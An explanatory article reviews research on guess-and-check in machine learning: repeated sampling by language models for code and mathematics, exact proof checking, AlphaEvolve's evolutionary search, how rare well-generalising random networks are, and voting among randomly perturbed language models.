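The figures from Li and colleagues allow a partial check of that estimate. On average, 0.73% of the largest model's samples passed the examples, so ten submissions picked at random would include a passing program for at most 7.3% of problems. The success rate would fall by a factor of more than four. The actual drop would be larger, because many programs that pass the examples are still wrong and the passing samples are concentrated on some problems. A factor of 100 is possible but is a guess.

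Davis also suggested that the number of samples might grow exponentially with the length of the program. If a 20-line program takes a million samples, a 200-line program might take a million to the tenth power, or 10⁶⁰. This treats the longer program as ten independent pieces that must all be right in the same attempt. Davis said that only an experiment could settle the question. Language models now write far longer programs, with better training, and can test and revise their work as they go.

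### What repeated attempts achieve

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) tested how many problems language models could solve through repeated attempts alone. The models made up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | Fixing issues in real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
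| Gemma-2B | Competition programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | Mathematics problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |

With 250 attempts per issue, a weaker model solved more of the software issues than the best system at the time, which solved 43% in a single attempt. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

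For most models and tasks, the share *c* of problems solved after *k* attempts roughly followed

*c* ≈ exp(*akᵇ*),

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted to each case. This growth is much slower than it would be if all problems were equally hard. If every software issue had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 30 attempts would solve more than 99% of them. If every programming problem had a 0.02% chance with Gemma-2B, 10,000 attempts would solve about 86%, not 7.1%. The averages hide a large group of problems on which the model almost never succeeds, and for those, repetition is nearly as hopeless as random typing.

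Some correct answers to mathematics problems may be lucky, since the answer is often just a number. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to school-level problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found valid reasoning in over 90%. They did not check solutions by the much smaller Pythia-160M, so luck may account for more of its 57%.

### Why exact checkers matter

Having a correct answer among 10,000 attempts is useful only if something can identify it. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted a harder set of mathematics problems, the share with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.4% after 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the correct answers without an answer key, either by taking the most common answer or by using a second model trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest gain by any method in the share of problems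 answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A correct answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts will not be the most common, and the scoring model did not reliably identify it.

In the earlier example with 1,010 passing programs, guess and check usually returned a faulty one because the test was imperfect. A proof checker does not have this problem. Lean, for example, is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a computer can check every step against fixed rules and reject any proof with an invalid step. With an exact checker, a long search takes more computing time but doesn't make the result less trustworthy.

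In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, and published the result as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

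People can rely on the result without knowing how Claude found the steps or how many attempts failed. They do have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. A proof covers every case in its statement, whereas ordinary software tests check only some inputs and can pass incorrect programs or fail correct ones.

### Feeding the results back

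The attempts in these sampling experiments were independent, so a near miss did not improve the next one. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, builds new programs from earlier ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as a loop modelled on natural selection, in which a language model varies programs and an evaluator scores them.

The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and the evaluator. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

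1. It picks some of the better programs found so far from a database and puts them into a prompt.
2. The language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The system compiles the new program, runs it and scores it.
4. If the program is correct and ranks high enough, it goes into the database for later rounds.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how the system avoids filling the database with copies of one early success. It can keep several separate populations, or the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. This preserves programs that currently perform worse but may contain ideas that become useful later.

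AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies 4 × 4 grids with 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers. Large grids can be split repeatedly into smaller ones, and the saving recurs each time a grid is split.

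Finding such a method amounts to writing a fixed 16 × 16 × 16 block of numbers as a sum of simple pieces, with one multiplication for each piece. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these pieces, starting from a standard one that uses gradient descent. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it by the smallest number of pieces it reached and how often it reached that number. Reaching 49 pieces more often therefore raised a version's score, even if it had not yet reached 48. The evaluator also rounded the numbers in each piece to whole or half values so that it could check that the sum was exact.

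People still do much of the work of setting up a good search, and whoever designs the scoring rules deserves some of the credit when it succeeds. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering unstated requirements and the scoring rules that best led it to valid solutions.

*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor to AlphaEvolve, matched or beat the original's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. It also beat two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with the same budget. CodeEvolve can run on models with downloadable parameters, so the approach does not depend on one company's language model.

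### What the generator contributes

AlphaCode's samples solve programming problems far more often than random text would. A 20-line program might contain 400 characters. Random typing with 95 possible characters would produce any particular text of that length about once in 10⁷⁹¹ attempts. Many different texts solve the same problem, but far too few for random typing to match AlphaCode, which passed the examples with 0.73% of its samples.

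Li and colleagues measured part of the effect of training with a smaller version of AlphaCode, which had about a billion parameters. They varied the first stage of training and then trained every version on competition problems as usual. With ten submissions allowed, the versions solved these shares of the problems:

| First stage of training | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
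| None | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| Mostly ordinary text | 9.7% | 16.1% | 21.2% |
| Code in many languages | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% |

The version first trained on code solved more problems with 1,000 samples than the version without that first stage solved with 100,000.

The model's output also depends on the problem it is given. For one selection of problems, 17.1% of samples were correct given the original description. When the researchers rewrote the description to ask for the opposite, only 0.1% of samples solved the original problem. The model was therefore not just producing typical competition programs, some of which happened to pass the tests.

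AlphaCode might still have memorised the answers, but Li and colleagues found little sign of that. All the evaluation problems were newer than the training data, and copying complete solutions from that data would have solved none of them. AlphaCode's programs shared passages with the training data, as human solutions do, but these were mostly routine code for reading the input.

Novikov and colleagues removed or replaced parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and tested each variant on the matrix problem and on a geometry problem about how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In one variant, the language model always received the original program instead of better ones from the database. In another, a smaller language model wrote all the changes. Both variants scored worse than the full system on both problems, so a stronger generator and feedback from earlier rounds each helped. No variant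 replaced the language model with blind edits, so the comparison does not show how well selection would have worked without a trained generator.

Training changes which programs a system is likely to generate, and tests then select among those it generates. Without filtering, AlphaCode's solve rate stayed flat however many programs it generated, because its ten submissions were still random picks from the same distribution. Filtering cannot help if the system never generates a working program. Brown and colleagues tried eight models from the Pythia family on competition programming, and none solved any problem in 10,000 attempts. They suspect Pythia's training data contained too little code.

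## Experiments with neural networks drawn at random

The Pythia models failed at competition programming, but even a weak language model is extraordinarily rare among the possible settings of its parameters. Pythia 31M, from the same family, has about 31 million parameters, which start training with random values from a standard distribution. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that the chance of drawing the trained model from that distribution is about 1 in 10 to the power 360 million. This is about the same as the chance of correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

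### Measuring the space around one model

Nobody could check such a figure by drawing networks. Scherlis and Belrose instead started from the trained model and measured how far its parameters can move before its behaviour changes:

1. They picked a random direction, which specifies how much each parameter moves relative to the others.
2. They found the distance at which the model's predictions became noticeably different.
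3. They repeated this for many directions and combined the distances into a volume, giving more weight to parameter values that the starting distribution often produces.

An altered model counted as noticeably different if its KL divergence from the original model, averaged over 20 passages of text, exceeded 0.01 nats. KL divergence is the extra loss the altered model would have if the next tokens were drawn from the original model's predictions. Random guessing, by comparison, gives a loss of about 11 nats.

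The estimate is probably too low. The simplest version of the method weights each direction by its distance raised to the power of the number of parameters. With 31 million parameters, a direction that extends 1% further than another gets about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight. Rare, long directions therefore contain nearly all the volume, and a random sample almost always misses them.

Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by sampling more in the directions where behaviour changes slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They still do not know how accurate their estimates are. The figure is nearly 12 decimal digits per parameter, although a 32-bit number stores only about seven. Either the estimate is far too low, or training moved many parameters to values that the starting distribution rarely produces.

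The figure also covers only networks that are close to this one model and behave almost identically to it. By the trend that Scherlis and Belrose measured, raising the allowed difference in behaviour from 0.01 nats to 1 nat would remove only about 31 million of the 360 million zeros.

The figure does not count networks elsewhere in the space, even those that compute exactly the same thing. Many such networks exist because swapping two units, the small computing elements that make up a layer, along with their connections leaves the outputs unchanged. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. The figure also leaves out different language models that are equally good. The chance of drawing *some* model as good as Pythia 31M is therefore larger than the chance of drawing Pythia 31M itself, by an unknown factor.

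Networks that work are so rare that nobody could build a language model by drawing networks at random and checking each one. Researchers can still test whether random networks that fit their training examples also generalise, but only on tasks small enough that some random draws fit the examples.

### Guess and check with a handful of images

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) ran guess and check on a version of LeNet, a small image network, with more than 10,000 parameters. The network had to distinguish two classes of picture from CIFAR-10 or from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They drew every parameter uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until a network classified every training image correctly.

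The experiments used between 2 and 32 training images. Larger sets quickly become impractical because even with 32 images, tossing a coin for each label would get them all right only about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

In their slides on the study, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues note that LeNet can get every training image right and 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the networks found by guess and check had test accuracy "comparable to SGD".

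To explain this, they proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that settings that generalise well take up most of the space of parameter settings that fit the training data. If that is true, gradient descent mainly saves time, and almost any other way of finding a network that fits the data would lead to similar results on new images.

Their comparison depended on how they grouped the networks. Once LeNet gets every training image right, multiplying its *weights* (the parameters that multiply its inputs) by 10 lowers the loss without changing any answer. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled all the networks to a common size and compared random networks with trained ones only where the losses were similar. According to the slides, SGD would do "much much better" without this grouping, because most random networks had higher losses. Reaching a low loss is part of what SGD does, so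 the grouping removes some of its advantage.

For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues replaced guess and check with two searches that use no gradients. One changed a single parameter at a time, and the other tried random changes to the best network so far. Both found networks that generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. These searches are forms of step-by-step selection, so, as the researchers note, the results do not directly support the volume hypothesis. The results do suggest that networks can generalise well without gradients.

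### SGD with better starting values

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the starting values used in the earlier study had put SGD at a disadvantage. They took 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 LeNet networks that classified all 16 correctly using SGD, and another 2,000 using random drawing. With the earlier study's starting values, between −1 and 1, the SGD networks classified an average of 83.6% of new images correctly, and the randomly drawn networks 82.8%. With better starting values, the SGD average was 96.3%.

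Starting values between −1 and 1 are large for this network and make its outputs large. As soon as SGD gets all 16 images right, these large outputs make the loss tiny and its slopes almost zero, so training effectively stops. The boundary between the two classes may then lie very close to some of the training images. Kaiming initialisation, the usual method, scales the starting values to keep the outputs moderate. Training then continues after every answer is right and moves the boundary further from the images.

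The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check. LeNet's units use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number therefore multiplies the final outputs by the same number, so the largest output remains the largest.

Peleg and Hein also examined networks trained by SGD from good starting values after a single pass through the images, when their losses were about as high as those of the random networks. Even among networks with similar losses, the ones trained by SGD were more accurate.

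A random network that fits 16 images does clearly better than random guessing, but it makes more than four times as many errors as a network trained by SGD from good starting values. Peleg and Hein conclude that networks as good as SGD's make up only a small part of the space of networks that fit the training images. The volume hypothesis therefore fails here if "generalises well" means matching SGD, but not if it means doing much better than chance.

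They then varied the size of the networks. Widening the layers improved the results of networks trained with SGD but left those of random networks mostly unchanged, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made both worse, which they attribute to the *architecture* (the network's layout rather than the values of its parameters), though they do not claim that extra depth always hurts.

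### Counting networks that are too rare to draw

Random guesses among ten classes would label all the images in a set of 600 correctly about once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts, so testing larger training sets requires another method. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated what guess and check would find instead of running it. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so their base network, which has 75,958 weights, has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. They estimated the relative number of settings that produce each combination of training and test accuracy.

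Physicists call such a count a *density of states* and estimate it with the Wang–Landau algorithm. The algorithm wanders from network to network and keeps a table with an estimated count *g* for each combination of accuracies. Every count starts at 1. Each step then works as follows:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine.
2. Accept the new network with probability min(1, *g*(old)/*g*(new)), where *g*(old) and *g*(new) are the current counts for the two networks' combinations. The walk therefore always accepts a move to a combination that looks rarer, but often rejects a move to one that looks more common.
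3. Multiply the count for the walk's current combination by a factor *f*, which starts at about 2.718.

If the table were exact, the walk would spend equal time on every combination. So once the visits are roughly even, the algorithm replaces *f* with its square root to make later corrections finer. It repeats this process until *f* is almost 1. The final counts are correct up to a common multiplier, which is enough to find the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors.

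Pakman and colleagues ran several of these walks in parallel, each covering part of the range of test accuracies, and swapped networks between them. The longest run took 645 hours. The number of networks fell so steeply on either side of the most common accuracy that guess and check would almost always return a network with an accuracy close to it.

The table compares that accuracy with the average for gradient descent adapted to weights of +1 and −1. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing. With ten classes, random guessing would score 10%.

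| Images and network | 30 examples: random / trained | 300 examples: random / trained | 600 examples: random / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
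| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

In all six rows, the gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30. For the base network on MNIST, it fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. For the deeper network on MNIST, the gap widened from 8.3 points with 300 examples to 12.6 with 600, but this may be due to chance because the trained network's results with 300 examples varied widely between runs.

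Whether gradient descent's advantage shrank also depends on the measure. On MNIST, the random base network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. By this ratio, the advantage grew for all three networks on MNIST and shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, reached a conclusion more favourable to the volume hypothesis. They used methods for simulating molecules to measure *entropy*, the logarithm of the volume taken up by networks with a given training loss and test performance. Across four tasks, the high-entropy networks, which a random draw would tend to find, generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD. In the version published in 2026, they add that this advantage is larger in narrower networks. According to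 Pakman and colleagues, it disappears in one of the examples once the network is wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues think the amount of data explains the conflict, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images and Yang and colleagues used far more. Their own results fit this explanation but do not confirm it. Gradient descent still did better than random networks in all 18 of their comparisons, so they did not reach the point where random networks catch up. The studies also used different tasks and kinds of weights.

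### Why random parameters do not give random rules

Guess and check selects networks without testing them on new cases, yet these networks do much better than chance on such cases. If random parameters produced every rule equally often, the no-free-lunch theorem for learning would make this impossible.

Random parameters produce some rules far more often than others, because many different settings compute the same rule. Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied this in 2019 with networks that sort strings of bits into two classes. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary, probabilities varied by orders of magnitude between rules and fell roughly exponentially as a rule's description got longer.

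De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2019), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved a version of this for very wide ReLU networks with random parameters. For a string of *n* bits, they asked how many bits someone must flip to change the network's answer. Choosing the bits as cleverly as possible, it takes on average at least about

√(*n* / (2π ln *n*))

flips. Choosing them at random, the number grows in proportion to *n*, and simulations put it at about *n*/3. For 1,000 bits, these figures are about 5 and 330. For a rule drawn uniformly from all possible rules, they are 1 and 2. Neighbouring inputs therefore tend to get the same answer from a random network, so a training example carries information about the cases around it.

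This is a bias towards one kind of simplicity. The parity of a set of bits has a very short description, but flipping any one of them changes the answer. De Palma and colleagues point out that the probability of a random network computing the parity of all *n* bits falls exponentially with *n*. Guess and check would therefore do badly on a task whose true rule was parity.

The bias also depends on the network's design. With tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the number of flips needed can shrink exponentially as the network gets deeper. According to Pakman and colleagues, a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues found that pushing networks towards such chaotic behaviour weakens the simplicity bias and harms generalisation. Pakman and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Teney and colleagues, which found that most of an architecture's parameter space produces rules of one characteristic complexity,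 often a low one.

A made-up example shows how this bias combines with data. Suppose random draws produce the true, simple rule once in a million draws. Another 10 million complicated rules fit the training examples, and each turns up once in a trillion draws. Together they turn up ten times as often as the simple rule, so guess and check returns the simple rule only 9% of the time. If each further example rules out half of the complicated rules, ten more examples leave about 10,000 of them. Guess and check then returns the simple rule 99% of the time, but it takes about eleven times as many draws.

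Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, use similar reasoning to explain why training on a small dataset never yields the better networks that training on a large one does, even though those networks would also fit the small dataset. They argue that the better networks take up less space than worse ones that also fit. More data shrinks the space around the worse ones. In one of their tests, a network trained on 60 examples had the most space around it when the loss covered only those examples. When the loss covered 600 examples, that space shrank sharply, and a network trained on all 600 had the most space.

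### Treating draws as hypotheses

In 2024, Berchenko and, separately, Buzaglo and colleagues connected this bias to the theory of learning from examples. Pakman and colleagues explain that if a single guess produces the true rule with probability *p*, guess and check tries at most about 1/*p* different rules on average, because the true rule always fits the examples. The rule it finds is therefore about as trustworthy as one found by searching a list of 1/*p* rules.

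The union bound then applies with 1/*p* in place of the number of candidates, however many parameters the network has. For a yes/no rule as rare as the estimate for Pythia 31M, about 82 billion examples would make an error rate above 1% very unlikely. Using that many examples is feasible, unlike making 10 to the power 360 million random draws.

This also shows that the volume hypothesis is incomplete, because whether a network generalises well depends on the true rule as well as on the network and the training set. Pakman and colleagues therefore call the hypothesis "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. They regard it as a consequence of simplicity bias, which one can measure without knowing the true rule. Most networks that fit the training data generalise when the architecture often produces the true rule.

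### What the proofs show about width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. In their task, the learner must reconstruct a hidden grid of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the grid's entries. The network is a chain of grids multiplied together, sometimes with a simple function applied in between. Its depth is the number of grids in the chain, and its width is the size of the inner grids.

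As the width grows, with random parameters on the usual scale and certain functions between the grids,

P(generalises | fits the measurements) − P(generalises) → 0.

When the random grids are very wide, their product behaves like a grid of independent random numbers. The training measurements fix some combinations of those numbers and leave the others as random as before. Fitting the data therefore provides no information about the rest of the grid, and guess and check does no better than drawing one grid at random without checking it against the data. Earlier work proved that gradient descent from small starting values succeeds in some of these cases, so the optimiser is necessary there.

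Depth has the opposite effect. When many random grids are multiplied together, the rows of the product become almost exact multiples of a single row, which makes the product close to what mathematicians call *rank one*. A 5 × 5 grid normally has 25 free numbers, but a rank-one grid of that size has only nine. If the hidden grid is also rank one, few wrong answers fit a suitable set of measurements. Alexander and colleagues proved that the chance that guess and check fails shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth.

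Experiments that used 15 measurements to reconstruct a 5 × 5 rank-one grid confirmed both effects. The proof about depth assumes that the hidden grid is rank one and that no function is applied between the grids. Random deep networks succeed here because their bias matches the structure of the hidden grid, and the same bias would not help on a grid without this structure.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more general guarantee for ReLU networks. They analyse a network of width *W* and depth *D*, drawn uniformly from all those that fit *n* examples, with every parameter between fixed limits. If some smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* computes the true rule closely enough, then with high probability the share of new cases that the large network gets wrong is at most about

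*wdWD* / *n*,

leaving out constants and logarithms.

The proof counts the ways the large network can contain the small one. A strongly negative constant can make a ReLU unit always output zero. The weights on that unit's outgoing connections then have no effect and can take any value. If the small network uses 10 of the 1,000 units in each layer, 990,000 of the million weights between two layers are free. The weights that carry the small network's calculation can also vary slightly. Large networks that contain the small one therefore take up an enormous volume. With enough examples, they far outweigh the networks that fit by coincidence.

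In 2024, Buzaglo and colleagues proved a similar result for weights restricted to a finite list of values. Madhow and Wang extend it to continuous weights and to training sets with some wrong labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error is at most about *W*ε, again leaving out several factors. This guarantee is weak for wide networks. With a width of 1,000, it is informative only if far fewer than 1 label in 1,000 is wrong.

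The result is compatible with the failure of wide networks in the grid task, because the bound gets worse as *W* grows. For any fixed number of examples, the bound becomes useless once the network is wide enough. Madhow and Wang describe their learning rule as unrealistic, but it separates the architecture's contribution from the optimiser's.

### The roles of architecture and optimiser

Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong version of the volume hypothesis from a weaker one. In the strong version, the probability that training produces a network depends only on the network's loss and on how often the starting distribution would produce it. They think this is probably false for real networks. In the weaker version, training may favour some networks within a low-loss region, but its chance of reaching a region is proportional to the region's volume. The architecture then makes simple rules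 common, and the optimiser finds a low loss without systematically steering towards complicated rules.

Researchers tested one prediction of this view on a network with 3.4 million parameters that classifies CIFAR-10 images. They trained one copy normally and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for bad answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned copy still fitted its training data but did worse on new images. By the end of training, it had less volume around it than the normal copy, as predicted. The volumes are rough estimates, and the result shows only that one deliberately damaged network was rarer than a good one.

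Peleg and Hein's result is hard to explain by volume alone, because SGD found unusually good networks among those that fit. It did so only with suitable starting values, so "the optimiser" has to include the choice of those values. But the architecture and 16 images were enough to raise accuracy from 50% to 82.8% without gradients. Volume and the optimiser both contributed in these experiments, and their shares changed with the task, the network's shape and the amount of data.

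### Small networks and small datasets

The direct tests of guess and check used at most 32 training images and two classes. Pakman and colleagues used 600 images and a network of 151,862 weights, but only by restricting each weight to two values. The full MNIST collection has 60,000 training images, and modern language models have billions of parameters. If the trend in percentage points continued, random networks might match trained ones on large datasets, but the error ratios on MNIST suggest the opposite.

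Language models also fit their data less exactly than these networks do. In these studies, guess and check kept only networks that got every training example right. A language model never predicts every token of its training text correctly, so researchers would have to choose a level of loss that counts as fitting, and the typical network might depend on that choice.

The method Scherlis and Belrose used works on larger models. But it measures the space around networks that training has already found, so it cannot show how a typical network of that size that fits the data would behave.

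## Experiments with random changes to trained models

Choosing networks at random works far better near a trained model than across the whole space of possible networks. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) started from language models that had finished *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They added a small random number to each parameter, and many of the altered models did better than the original at particular tasks. Developers usually get such gains from *post-training*, a later stage that adapts the model to particular uses.

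### How common helpful changes are

*Solution density* is the probability that a random change raises a model's score on a task by at least a chosen margin *m*. If θ stands for the model's parameters and *s* for its score,

δ(*m*) = P(*s*(θ + ε) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*),

where ε holds one random number per parameter, drawn from a bell curve of width σ. Gan and Isola used a σ of 0.001 for these measurements. If the density for a five-point gain were 1%, then 5,000 random changes would include about 50 that gained five points or more.

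In the Qwen2.5 family of models, the share of random changes that left the score at least as high as before rose with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it rose from 0% with 0.5 billion parameters to 64% with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. This is a weak test, because a change that makes no real difference will pass it about half the time. But the share that raised the score by at least five points also rose with size.

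The changes that helped most with one task often hurt others, so Gan and Isola describe a large model as surrounded by a thicket of specialists. Near a small model, they say, good changes are rare and hard to find.

The effect also appears in a small network that continues curves. Researchers tried 1,000 random changes to the network and looked for ones that would make it correctly extend a particular straight line. In an untrained network, small changes barely affected the predictions, and larger ones produced different curves, but none extended the line well. After pretraining on a mixture of straight lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, some of the changed networks did extend it well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already extended the line almost perfectly, and the changed versions all behaved much alike, so guessing didn't help.

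### Guessing, keeping the best and voting

Gan and Isola turned this into a method called RandOpt:

1. Make up to 5,000 copies of the model, each with its own random change.
2. Score every copy on 200 practice questions with known answers.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. Give each new question to all 50 and return their most common answer.

The first three steps are guess and check, since no copy builds on another's results. Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, giving each method the same amount of training computation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in some of their tests.

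| Model | Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | School mathematics | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Classifying chemical reactions | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Simple programming | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 40.5 |

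RandOpt matched or beat reinforcement learning in most of the tests, but it had the advantage of answering each question 50 times, while the models trained with PPO and GRPO answered once. When Gan and Isola also used voting with those models, the models reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. In the Llama test, neither reinforcement learning method improved on the original model, so RandOpt's lead there may be due more to those training runs than to random guessing.

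Some of the gain was also superficial. In a test on school mathematics, 19.0 percentage points of RandOpt's accuracy came from questions the original model had solved but answered in a format the checker rejected. Another 12.3 points came from questions the original model had got wrong.

### Similar gains without changing the model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing the model's parameters. Instead, they added a random bias to the score the model gives each possible next token, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Each candidate had its own set of biases, which stayed the same for every token and every question. They then selected 50 candidates and took a vote among them, as in RandOpt.

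They also tried plain sampling with no selection. The unchanged model answered each question 50 times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the most common answer won. These are the results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in percent correct:

| Task | Original | Changed weights | Changed outputs | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
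| Olympiad problems | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| Simple programming | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| Classifying chemical reactions | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

This comparison used 5,000 candidates with changed weights but only 1,000 with changed outputs. When both methods had 5,000, Dufour and colleagues found no clear difference between them in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The method with changed outputs did better in three of the other six and worse in three.

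The result for plain sampling on Countdown undermines the original interpretation the most. Gan and Isola had reported that voting with the same unchanged model reached only 66.8%, which suggested that voting alone could not explain RandOpt's success.

Small changes to the weights may work much like changes to the outputs because they mainly shift the token scores. On Countdown, Dufour and colleagues found that when changed weights altered the model's top token, a linear estimate of the shift in scores predicted the new top token 89.7% of the time.

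Their experiments show that RandOpt's accuracy is not good evidence for a thicket of specialists, because a frozen model can achieve about the same accuracy. But the experiments don't rule out such a thicket, and they stop at 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola measured density up to 32 billion.

### What variety, selection and voting each do

Voting helps only if the answers vary, because 50 identical answers are no better than one. The right answer must also be the most common one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably fail, but a vote among 50 attempts will almost always succeed. If the model instead gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, adding votes makes failure more likely.

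For the strong model on Countdown, nearly all the improvement came from variety among the altered models and voting on their answers. On 200 new questions, the altered models that RandOpt selected averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for randomly altered models and 67.7% for the original. The best single altered model beat the original by 11 points on the practice questions but by only 2.4 points on the new ones. Luck could produce the 11-point lead, since the best of a few thousand equally accurate models would be 11 or 12 points ahead on 200 questions if their mistakes were unrelated.

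Selection can help only if whatever did well on the practice questions persists for later ones. Changed weights and fixed biases persist, but plain sampling uses fresh randomness for every token, so a lucky run on the practice questions does not affect later answers.

Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose random variations were more often bad. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 12.5% by itself and 24.9% with plain sampling and voting. Selection and voting raised this to 33.2% with changed weights and 40.4% with changed outputs. On simple programming, plain sampling cut the score of an even smaller model from 27.0% to 11.8%, while the methods with selection kept it at 27.2% and 28.5%. Selection discards the candidates that do badly in practice, so they can't outvote the rest.

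Selection partly serves to set how much randomness to use. When Dufour and colleagues made plain sampling less random, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 34.3% on Countdown. With the smallest model, plain sampling did slightly better than both other methods on school mathematics, so selection wasn't always necessary for weak models either.

Selection can also reward a shortcut. On the chemistry task, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 6.3% to 31.9%, which is exactly what a model would score by always naming the most common type of reaction.

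### Testing the selected changes on new questions

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested in November 2026 whether selected changes still help on new questions without a vote to boost them. For each of 18 models, they made 300 random changes at each of several sizes and scored them on 32 items. They then scored the best 20 again on 64 new items. A change counted as a success if it still beat the original model by at least ten percentage points and the changed model wrote fluently.

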